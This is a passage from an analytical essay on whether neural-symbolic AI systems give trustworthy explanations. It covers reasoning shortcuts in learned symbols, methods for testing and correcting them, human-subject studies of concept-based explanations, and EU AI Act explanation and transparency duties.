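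*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses named concepts instead of pixels. Each explanation is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the result if they stay unchanged. A person could easily understand that "head" and "legs" were sufficient for "pedestrian". But the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining concepts, and twenty concepts have over a million combinations. The explanation also depends on whether "legs" correctly describes something inside the network, so the grounding problem recurs for the concepts themselves.

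There is little evidence on how people cope with explanations of this kind. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning to make networks explainable, and found few that involved human subjects.

If a program highlights the pixels that were sufficient for the network's output, people can probably use them to notice when the network has relied on the wrong part of the image. When the highlighted area for "red light" lies on a pedestrian, the viewer can see that something is wrong, which neither the trace through the rules nor the correct decision to stop would reveal. If the area lies on the traffic light, the viewer knows only that those pixels were enough for the network, not what the network recognized in them.

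## Testing and correcting symbols without reading the network

A developer can test whether a network recognizes pedestrians without knowing how it does so. The developer shows it photographs, compares its symbols with people's labels, and retrains it where the two disagree. Defenders of neural-symbolic systems can therefore answer the opacity argument by saying that people can check a grounding even if they cannot explain it. The strength of this answer depends on whether the developer has annotated images, extra rules, a second task, or only the original labels.

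### With annotated symbols

The simplest check is to compare each symbol with people's labels on new images. If a network finds the pedestrian in all of 1,000 test images that contain one, its true miss rate is probably below 0.3%, because a network with that miss rate would find every pedestrian only about 5% of the time. The developer also needs images without pedestrians to measure false alarms.

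Reasoning shortcuts are easier to detect than rare errors. If the network labels every lone pedestrian a red light, ten photographs of lone pedestrians will reveal the mistake, provided someone thinks to include them. Detecting errors in rare conditions takes more test images. If only 20 of the 1,000 images show a pedestrian at night, the network could detect all 20 and still miss almost 14% of pedestrians at night.

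In their 2026 review, Marconato and colleagues recommend standard measures such as accuracy and confusion matrices, which show how often the network assigns each symbol to each kind of image. They also describe a cruder measure called collapse, which equals 1 − p/m if the network uses only p of m possible values. A network that uses five of the ten digits has a collapse of 0.5. A network that reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3 has a collapse of 0, because it still uses all ten. The confusion matrix would reveal this swap, and a developer could undo it by renaming the two symbols. Renaming cannot repair a network that reads both digits as 7, because its output is the same for both.

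These tests don't affect the third step of the opacity argument, since the network is as hard to read as before. They considerably weaken the fourth step, which says that nobody can confirm the symbols by reading the system. A measured error rate is evidence for the symbols that doesn't depend on reading the system, but it applies only to conditions like those in the test images.

Developers can also train on annotated symbols, which Marconato and colleagues call the most direct remedy. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut this way requires annotations for every combination of symbols, because a flexible enough network can fit all the annotated combinations and still assign wrong symbols to the rest, as long as those symbols produce the right labels. Under the stop rule, people would have to annotate all three situations that lead to "stop". With twenty symbols, there are more than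 a million combinations.

A network that reads objects separately needs far fewer annotations. If it reads one digit at a time, labels for the ten digits cover all 100 pairs, because it cannot read a 5 differently depending on its neighbor. Street scenes are harder to divide, because the designer would need a box around each object, drawn by annotators or by another network that makes its own mistakes.

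### One labeled example per symbol

Prototype-based grounding is meant to provide the benefit of annotation with very few labels. The network computes a prototype, or reference point, for each symbol from one or more labeled images. It then turns each new image into a list of numbers and measures the distance from that list to every prototype. The closer the image is to the prototype for "3", the higher the probability of "3".

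*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines this with the rules. For two digits that sum to 10, the program takes pairs with that sum from a stored list of solutions. The sum alone doesn't favor any of these pairs, so the program weights each one by how well it matches the prototypes. Suppose the first image gets 0.5 for "3" and 0.4 for "8", and the second gets 0.6 for "7" and 0.2 for "2". The pair 3 and 7 then scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the pair 8 and 2 scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If these were the only candidates, the training target for the first image would be 79% "3" and 21% "8".

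With one labeled image per digit, plus altered copies of it, the method classified 96% of digits correctly on the task with even and odd pairs. An earlier method, whose search for digit pairs does not use prototypes, classified 27% correctly. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, the scores were 99% and 32%. An existing prototype network with a training penalty designed for each task did about as well as the new method, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labeled images.

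According to the review by Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labeled example per symbol can exclude as many shortcuts as full annotation. The proof assumes that the numbers the network computes for images form a separate cluster for each symbol. Handwritten digits come close to meeting this assumption, but images of pedestrians vary much more. In the review's overview, no remedy tested on the real driving images of BDD-OIA, including prototypes and direct annotation, prevented all shortcuts.

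Unfamiliar images cause a further problem because the probabilities depend only on differences between squared distances. An image with squared distances of 1 and 5 from two prototypes gets a probability of 98% for the nearer one. So does an image with squared distances of 100 and 104, although it resembles neither. A developer could have the system reject images that are too far from every prototype, but would have to choose the cutoff.

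### With more rules or more tasks

A designer can add rules that wrong symbols would break, without annotating any symbols. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A network that labels pedestrians "red light" would break this rule when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light.

However, the network can still satisfy the rule by also not reporting the green light. Suppose the symbols are "green light", "red light" and "pedestrian", the car must stop for either of the last two, and no scene has both lights. Of the six situations that can occur, four lead to "stop" and two to "go". Without the rule against reporting both lights, 6⁴ × 2² = 5,184 maps fit the labels. With it, 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024 maps fit, and 1,023 of them are wrong. The rule works much better if people have also marked the green lights, because a pedestrian in front of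 a correctly identified green light then has only one possible reading.

Designers cannot always make a task less ambiguous by adding to its rules. In digit addition, for example, they cannot change what "plus" means. They can instead train the system on several tasks that share the same symbols, as Marconato and colleagues proposed in 2023, so that a map has to produce the right labels for every task.

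Adding tasks does not always rule out wrong maps. With the two training pairs discussed earlier, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, labels for both sum and product still leave three wrong maps, contrary to the 2026 review. The same ambiguity affects any pair of different numbers. Two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, so the labels determine which numbers are present but not which image shows which number.

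Adding one new pair would help, but adding more labels of the same kind for these two pairs would not. For example, the training data could also include a 4 with a 3, labeled 7 and 12.

| Map | Reading of the new pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 and 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 and 5 exchanged | 5 and 3 | 8 | 15 |
| 3 and 2 exchanged | 4 and 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both exchanged | 5 and 2 | 7 | 10 |

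Only the correct map gives both labels. The last map also gives the right sum, so the second task helps once the data connect the two original pairs.

If the tasks are chosen so that only one map from images to symbols fits all the labels, a network that gets every label right must have the right symbols. This applies only to the kinds of images in the training data. If the network has never trained on a snow-covered traffic light, the tasks don't constrain which symbol it assigns to one.

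### Without annotation

Reconstruction, which requires a second network to rebuild the image from the symbols, rules out maps that give different situations the same symbols, but it allows maps that swap symbols. It is also difficult to use on street scenes. Marconato and colleagues point out that rebuilding a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which may take extra annotations such as outlines. Two yes-or-no symbols cannot describe a street, so the second network also needs other information about the image. If that information reveals whether a pedestrian is present, the symbol no longer needs to encode it.

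If the labels leave a symbol undetermined, the system can at least report uncertainty about it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) does this with an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the system averages. The method, bears, trains the networks one after another, rewarding each for correct labels and for symbols that differ from the ensemble's average.

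Suppose one network labels pedestrians and red lights as "red light", a second labels them as "pedestrian", and both label green lights correctly. For an image of a lone pedestrian, both networks' labels lead to the decision to stop the car. Averaging their symbols gives 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". For a green light, the average stays near 1 for "green light". Averaging therefore makes the system uncertain about exactly the two symbols that it could have learned differently.

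This works because networks that fit the rules and labels perfectly must agree on any symbol that the rules and labels determine. If two such networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, but the labels don't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both networks may have learned the same shortcut. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. In tests on BDD-OIA, an ordinary ensemble reduced it from 84 points to 79, while the bears method reduced it to 58. This suggests that training networks separately is not enough to make them disagree where they should.

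A single network usually cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, because most systems treat symbols as independent. If such a network assigns "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability of "stop" then falls to 0.75, and training on the label pushes the network back toward certainty. The ensemble avoids this because each member predicts with certainty that there is some reason to stop.

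van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, get the same effect from one network. It starts with every symbol blank and fills them in step by step, taking into account those it has already filled in. For the lone pedestrian, it might choose "red light: yes" half the time and then add "pedestrian: no", and do the reverse the other half. The system repeats this many times and outputs the most common label.

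The team compared the methods on the task with even and odd digits. The last two columns give results for pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never occurred in training. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| System | Correct labels | Correct symbols | Calibration error of symbols | Correct labels, new pairs | Calibration error, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 85.4 |
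| DeepProbLog with bears | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 26.8 |
| Diffusion model, better version | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.02 | 11.2 |

Both methods made the system much less overconfident, but with either one it still could not read the digits and got nearly every new pair wrong. The paper reports the same 11.2, with the same spread between runs, for another digit task, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. On BDD-OIA, the calibration error was 16 points for bears, 19 for the diffusion model and 39 for plain DeepProbLog. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 84 and 58, because the two papers report very different values for the same baseline.

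This kind of uncertainty changes the argument's fourth step, because the system's output now shows which symbols a reader should not rely on, though not what was on the road. Under the stop rule, a system that was as uncertain as the labels permit would give one third to each of the three assignments that lead to "stop". Its output would then be 2/3 for "red light" and 2/3 for "pedestrian" on every image with a reason to stop. An explanation with those numbers would no longer mislead, but it would give no information beyond the decision.

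This uncertainty is more useful for deciding what to annotate. On a task with colored shapes, Marconato and colleagues started with a version of DeepProbLog trained on ten labeled red squares, then requested labels for the objects whose symbols were most uncertain. Symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests when they used bears to estimate uncertainty, but leveled off at around 75% when they used plain DeepProbLog's uncertainty or chose objects at random.

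Uncertainty about an ambiguous symbol also differs from uncertainty about an unfamiliar object. The networks in an ensemble disagree about a symbol when the training labels allow more than one reading of it. They may still agree on a wrong symbol for something missing from their training data, such as a person in a carnival costume.

### Before training

An ensemble finds undetermined symbols only after several rounds of training. By contrast, a program called countrss, which Bortolotti and colleagues released with their test suite, needs no images and estimates the number of shortcuts from the rules and a list of the situations in the data. Counting by hand is impractical for all but the smallest tasks, since even three yes-or-no symbols allow 8⁸ maps (about 17 million) before the labels rule any out. The program represents each map as a grid of zeros and ones and writes the conditions on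 the grid as a logical formula. A solver then estimates how many grids satisfy the formula.

A developer can run the count twice, once with the situations that occur in the data and once with every possible situation. If only the first count is above zero, collecting data on the missing situations will help. If both are above zero, the rules are ambiguous, and more data of the same kind cannot determine what the symbols mean.

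The program assumes that the network reads independent parts of the input separately. A network that reads the whole image at once can learn many more maps, so it may still learn a shortcut when the count is zero. Marconato and colleagues say that dropping this assumption would make the formula far too large for current solvers.

The exhaustive search by Takemura and colleagues can certify that there are no shortcuts, whereas countrss estimates their number. If the search finds wrong maps, a second program excludes them by adding at most as many conditions as there are wrong maps. Finding the smallest sufficient set of conditions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

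A condition can be as simple as a label for one kind of image. In the earlier example with four images, two well-chosen labels are enough. In less favorable tasks, people have to label every kind of image that the network could still read in more than one way. The traffic task with 1,024 maps is one of these, because a label for one situation gives the network no information about the others.

A certificate affects the opacity argument in the same way as a good set of tasks, by making correct labels evidence of correct symbols. It holds only if the rules are right, the labels contain no errors and the network fits them perfectly. A real system that gets 97% of labels right also gets some symbols wrong, and the certificate does not show which ones.

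### Sets of symbols at run time

A user of a finished system needs to know how far to trust the symbols it assigns to a particular image. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) replaces each symbol's single value with a set of plausible values. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees how often such a set contains the true value.

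The method needs annotated images that the network did not train on. For each image, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true value, so worse predictions get higher scores. It then sorts the n scores in ascending order and, for a permitted error rate of α, sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 images and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. On a new image, the system keeps every value whose score does not exceed the threshold.

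Suppose the threshold is 0.85 for both dashcam symbols, so the system keeps any value whose probability is at least 0.15. With the earlier outputs of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", it reports "yes" for "red light" and "yes or no" for "pedestrian". The car stops whether or not there is a pedestrian, and a reader can see that the system has not ruled one out.

However, the guarantee holds only on average across all images. Suppose lone pedestrians appear in 5% of images, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 in each of them. The true value, "no", has a probability of 0.1, so the system leaves it out. The set for "red light" is wrong for every lone pedestrian, yet it can still contain the true value in 90% of all images. A reasoning shortcut that affects only an uncommon situation can therefore persist even when the guarantee holds.

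Covering many symbols at once also requires more annotated images and makes the sets larger. To be right about all 20 symbols in 90% of images, the simplest version of the method allows each symbol an error rate of only 0.5%, which requires at least 199 annotated images per symbol. Bortolotti and colleagues use a different statistic, called an e-value, to avoid enlarging the sets.

The system also uses the rules to remove values that do not fit together. Suppose the sets for two digits are {7} and {5, 6}, and a separate set for their sum is {11, 12}. The digits can only add up to 12 or 13, so the system drops 11 from the set of sums. It also drops 6, because 7 + 6 = 13 and 13 is not in that set. This leaves 7 + 5 = 12. If the set of possible digit pairs and the set of sums each contain the true answer 95% of the time, both contain it at least 90% of the time. In those cases, this step removes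 no true answer as long as the rules are correct. But if one set misses the true answer, the step can delete the true answer from the other. For example, if the second digit were really a 4, the system would have dropped the correct sum, 11.

A variant needs no annotated symbols. The system builds a set of labels, then lists every symbol assignment from which the rules derive a label in that set. If the set contains the true label, the list contains the true assignment. For "stop", however, the list contains all three possible assignments, so the guarantee is least informative where the labels are ambiguous.

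Conformal sets quantify the assumption in the fourth step, but the number is reliable only if new images are like the annotated ones. More precisely, the old and new images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A car calibrated in summer and driven in snow does not meet this condition, and its sets may contain the truth much less often than that number indicates.

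### Interfaces that can report "unknown"

A rule layer that receives only a symbol's value cannot detect a dirty camera. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that designers write a contract for the boundary between network and rules. The contract lists assumptions, such as a working sensor and adequate light, and the properties that the network's output should have when they hold. Along with a symbol such as "pedestrian", the network would pass on the supporting evidence, the place and time to which the symbol applies, and an estimate of uncertainty. When an assumption fails, the network would output "unknown".

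The rules have to use the extra information. A designer could write a rule that the car may go only if both "red light" and "pedestrian" are known to be absent, so that the car stops if either is "unknown". Zheng and colleagues also suggest a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when something goes wrong.

This proposal changes the first step of the opacity argument, which is that the rule layer receives no information about the image except the symbols' values. An explanation could now include the conditions under which the network assigned a symbol, and a reader could check some of them independently. But Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda and do not test how well such contracts work. They also stress that a written contract is not itself a guarantee.

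Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as adequate light, which a light sensor can check without a neural network. But no simple sensor detects that an object is unlike anything in the training data, so the decision to report "unknown" may itself depend on an opaque network. A contract could also miss the dashcam shortcut, because a lone pedestrian in daylight violates no assumption about light or sensors, and the network reports a red light with high confidence.

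### Proofs stated in learned symbols

Unlike testing, formal verification covers every possible input. An engineer might want to prove that a self-driving car stops for every image that contains a pedestrian. But nobody can define "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so Xie and colleagues (2022) let designers state such properties in terms of learned symbols. Marconato and colleagues warn that the proof is then only as trustworthy as the grounding of those symbols.

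If the engineer states the property using the system's own "pedestrian" symbol, the proof may depend only on the traffic rule. The rule requires a stop whenever "pedestrian" is true, so the property holds for any network, including an untrained one. It even holds for a network that labels every pedestrian a red light and never outputs "pedestrian", because no image then meets the condition.

Using a second network, trained separately to recognize pedestrians, makes the property less trivial. The proof would then cover every image in which the second network detects a pedestrian, but not those in which it misses one. The engineer also cannot read the second network any better than the first.

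Shields, which are formal checks that block forbidden actions while a system is running, have the same weakness. Marra and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception. If an ambulance's network labeled a pedestrian as a red light, a shield that blocks "go" whenever "pedestrian" is true would not protect that pedestrian.

An engineer can still combine a proof with a test. If the proof shows that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, the car can fail to stop for a pedestrian only when the network has missed that person. The failure rate can therefore be no higher than the network's miss rate. For the network that found the pedestrian in all 1,000 test images, the miss rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The proof covers every image, but the 0.3% limit applies only to streets, weather and people like those in the test.

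## What a conditional explanation is still worth

Developers can also test a single network by comparing its decisions with the correct ones. A critic can therefore accept that people can test symbols and still conclude that a hybrid gains nothing from its rules. To judge this, suppose that a hybrid is as accurate as a single network that maps dashcam images directly to "stop" or "go", and that both have just driven past a pedestrian.

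### Compared with a single network

An engineer investigating a wrong decision by the single network has the image, the decision and many parameters to examine. In the hybrid, the engineer also has two symbol values and a rule, and can find out which part failed by replacing the network's values with the true ones, "no red light" and "pedestrian", and running the rule again. If the result is "stop", the network supplied a wrong symbol. If it is still "go", the rule is wrong. This test works however badly the symbols are grounded, because a person supplies the values. Two symbols have only four combinations of values, so someone can check the whole rule before anyone drives the car.

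The engineer can also edit the rule without changing the network, although wrong symbols can still make the result wrong, as they did with the ambulance exception. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) find a similar imbalance in AlphaGo, a program in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves in Go. A user can give it new rules of the game but cannot learn from it why a move is promising.

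Corrections are also more informative in a hybrid than in a single network, where "You should have stopped" only adds one more task label. In a hybrid, a correction such as "There was a pedestrian" identifies the wrong symbol, so it serves as a little symbol supervision. Marra and colleagues point out that developers can use such corrections to retrain the network so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

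Adding an extra output to the single network would let it report "pedestrian" next to its decision, so passengers in both cars would read the same word. But nothing guarantees that the single network's report is connected to its decision, and changing the report from "yes" to "no" would leave the decision as it was. In the hybrid, the decision depends on the reported value, at least if no leakage gets around the symbol's meaning. Both explanations are conditional on the symbols being right, but the single network's explanation also needs the report to reflect how the network reached its decision.

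An engineer therefore gains something from a conditional explanation, but experiments are needed to find out whether the people who use the decisions do too.

### Do people catch more mistakes?

Such experiments are fairly rare. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a review of conference papers from 2021 and 2022, Michel--Delétie and Sarker remark that researchers generally assess interpretability themselves. They also cite studies in which explanations of little use still made people rely too much on AI.

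*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with bottleneck models. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the model used symbols such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, and the model used symbols such as "striped chest". The model's last step was a weighted sum of six symbols. Each person received one of four levels of support and judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

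| Support from the model | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Decision only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Decision and symbols | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Decision and symbols that people can edit | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

Judging by the approximate figures, which are calculated from the two columns before them, every kind of support, including fixed symbols, seems to have made people worse at judging the birds the model got wrong, though none of the differences in that column is statistically significant. Results were better for the emails, where 68% of judgements were right with fixed symbols when the model was wrong, compared with 55% with the decision alone. The model by itself was right 80% of the time, and adding a person and six readable symbols raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

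People had some ability to spot wrong symbols. On the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. On the emails, where judging time pressure is partly a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. About a third of the people who could edit symbols never did. The others reached 86% on the birds, significantly better than the 79% for the decision alone, though they may have been more motivated. Conditions were also more favorable than usual, because the team chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

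*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment with experts. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions with help from a model that was right about 70% of them. Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they edited a symbol, compared with 82% of the rest. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helped participants trust the model about as much as it deserved. But participants may also have edited symbols when they already doubted the diagnosis. Those who edited symbols were right 78.6% of the time and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of this size.

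In the same work, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Showing them the symbols, such as the total of the player's cards, raised the share of good moves from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Letting them edit the symbols as well did not significantly increase the share further.

These mixed results fit *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which found that people followed an AI's wrong advice less when the explanation made the error easier to see. A symbol such as "striped chest" makes an error easy to see for someone looking at the bird. The symbol "time pressure" does so less reliably, and a list of symbols without the photograph wouldn't reveal the error at all.

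Some evidence suggests that readable reasons also attract trust. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. They rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 when its explanations derived the answer from general statements (deductive) and 3.44 when they argued from examples (inductive). The difference is small, and the rating doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. Bogani's team found weak evidence of the opposite effect, in that people who had edited symbols were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice than people who saw only its decisions. This was one question out of eight, and overall trust did not differ. Still, familiar names could plausibly raise trust in people who only read them and lower it in people who check them.

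Neither Bogani's team nor Furby's isolated the case that matters most to the opacity argument, where the decision is right but the symbol is false. Their participants could also see the email, photograph or cards, whereas someone who reads the log of a car's decisions a week later may have only the words.

### Where to draw the line between perception and rules

A designer could meet the definition of a neural-symbolic system with the single rule "if malignant, then operate". The network would make the diagnosis, and the rule would add a step that nobody doubted. A patient who asked why would learn that the lesion was malignant, which is what the patient wanted explained. The rule has some value, since a hospital could add an exception for patients too frail for surgery. Otherwise, the system is hardly more transparent than a network that outputs "operate".

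Suppose a system refers a patient for a biopsy if its neural network detects at least two of three findings: the lesion is wider than six millimeters, it has more than one color, and it has grown since the last photograph. A nurse can check all three with a ruler, a good lamp and the old photograph. The rule can also produce the right decision when the network gets one finding wrong. If all three findings are present and the network detects each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system will refer the patient in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases, but the full list of findings will be right in only 0.9³ = 72.9%. The decision can therefore be more reliable than the explanation, and the nurse can correct the explanation without knowing anything about neural networks. Doctors can use medical evidence to decide whether two of the three findings should be enough for a referral.

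A drawback of drawing the line lower is that the findings may not determine the diagnosis, and someone has to supply the step that combines them. Readable symbols are of limited use if that step is opaque too. The skin model in the study by Furby and colleagues predicted "malignant" from 22 named findings, such as "plaque" and "scale". Doctors' edits often made the list of findings more accurate but mostly failed to improve the model's diagnoses, and only 14 of the 93 edits changed a diagnosis at all. The step from findings to diagnosis was itself a small neural network, which evidently didn't weigh the findings as the doctors did.

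Some judgements cannot be broken into parts. In the pharmaceutical system that Rombach and colleagues propose, no checklist replaces the judgement behind a "critical" rating. They would require a person to confirm any rating that triggers a report to the regulator, and would send other cases to a person when the language model's confidence is low. The second safeguard is needed because the first does not catch a critical fault that the model has rated as minor, but neither catches such a fault if the model's confidence in that rating is high.

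The gain from a rule layer therefore depends on how much of the disputed judgement the rules cover. The number of rules doesn't show this, because a system could have hundreds of rules for scheduling the operation and still rely on a single symbol for the diagnosis.

### The reply from reliability

People accept a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended opaque computer simulations on similar grounds in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person can justifiably believe a result without being able to follow the process that produced it, if that process is reliable, meaning it gives correct results most of the time. They name four kinds of support for reliability: verification and validation, checks that the results are robust, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. If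 such support is enough to justify trusting a simulation, it could also be enough to justify trusting a symbol produced by a neural network, without anyone having to interpret the network.

The thermometer's readings are better supported than they seem, however. Its maker can mark the level of the liquid in ice water and in boiling water, then divide the distance between the marks evenly. Two checks are enough for a whole range of readings because the liquid expands almost evenly as it warms. Physicists know this even if most users don't, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a network behaves between its test images. A thousand correct answers about pedestrians in summer clothes are evidence about similar pedestrians, but we don't know how far that evidence extends to someone carrying a mattress.

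Reliability also has to be established for each symbol separately, because a record of success covers only the outputs that people have checked. A thermometer's record consists of temperature readings that people have compared with those of other thermometers. If developers train and monitor a car only by its decisions, ten years of correct stops are evidence that "stop" is reliable, but not that "pedestrian" is.

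A learned symbol can come close to the thermometer if people agree on when it applies, there are labeled test images from the conditions where the system will work, the developer has measured errors separately for the situations that matter, and someone keeps checking the symbol once the system is in use. "Pedestrian" could meet these conditions on city streets in daylight. "Malignant" might meet them better than "irregular border", because a laboratory can examine the tissue and settle whether a lesion was malignant, while two doctors can disagree about a border indefinitely. The symbol that explains least may be the easiest to calibrate, so a designer may have to choose between a symbol that helps people follow the reasoning and one whose reliability they can measure.

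When calibration succeeds, it answers much of the opacity argument, because it gives people a reason to rely on a symbol without knowing how the network produced it. But that reason rests on the symbol's reliability across many cases, so it doesn't show that the symbol was correct in the one case a person is complaining about.

### A refused benefit

Suppose a public authority pays a supplement to people who live alone. A network reads the scanned documents in each application and assigns the symbol "shares a household" where it applies, and a rule refuses the supplement to anyone with that symbol. A woman whose application fails may accept the rule but object that the symbol is wrong because she lives alone.

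The authority could reply that the symbol is right 98% of the time. If 300 of 10,000 applicants share a household and the network detects 90% of them, it assigns the symbol correctly to 270 people. If it also assigns the symbol to 2% of the 9,700 who live alone, that adds 194 people. The symbol is then right for 97.8% of all applicants, but 194 of the 464 refusals, or 42%, rest on a false statement, so the network's overall accuracy is a poor reason to disbelieve the woman.

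The conditional explanation is still very useful to her. A single network would leave her with a refusal and no idea what to dispute. The trace through the rules identifies one statement about her life, and she knows better than the authority whether it is true. She can send her lease, and an official can correct the symbol and run the rule again. The trace doesn't show which document led the network to its conclusion, perhaps an old letter addressed to a former partner, though knowing that would help her more.

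The explanation could also mislead an applicant. For example, the rule might refuse anyone who shares a household or has savings above a limit, and the network, trained only on past refusals, might confuse the two. An applicant with large savings would then read that he was refused for sharing a household, and would prove that he doesn't share one. Once the official corrected that symbol, the system would pay him money he isn't due. An official who corrects one symbol on appeal should therefore check the others.

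A decision is harder to contest when the symbol is "fit for work". The claimant has no document like a lease to send, and the network has made the entire disputed judgement itself, as with "malignant". A fair procedure would need a person to make the judgement afresh, without treating the network's output as settled.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers cases like these. Its Annex III, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

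The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives a right to an explanation to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer, here the authority, based on such a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Other laws can restrict this right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The EU's data protection law may do so for automated decisions. AlgoSoc quotes an opinion in which Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's highest court, read that law as requiring an explanation of the method and "the reasons for a certain result".

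A trace through the rules fits the wording of Article 86 well. "The system concluded from your documents that you share a household, and the rule excludes shared households" covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An authority using a single neural network would struggle to write such a sentence. But the article doesn't mention how the system arrived at its symbols, or whether the authority must disclose the evidence behind a disputed symbol or how often that symbol is wrong. The consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. On that reading, the woman should probably learn which letter counted against her.

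Information about reliability goes to the authority, not to her. Article 13, in the European Commission's edition, sets out the Act's transparency duties, which Recital 72 presents as a response to concerns about opacity. High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the accuracy found in testing, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. They must also include, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. The article doesn't expressly require an error rate for each symbol. A provider who reported only that 98% of decisions were correct might satisfy the duty to state accuracy without telling the authority how far to trust the symbol "shares a household".

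Article 26, in a European Commission copy from before the July 2026 amendments, also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. An authority that deletes its logs after six months may no longer have the symbol values when an applicant appeals in the eighth month.

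Most of this is not yet binding for benefit systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 113*, the duties in Articles 13 and 26 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Someone refused a benefit today could reasonably ask for an explanation under Article 86, and the authority could reasonably dispute that it owes one yet.
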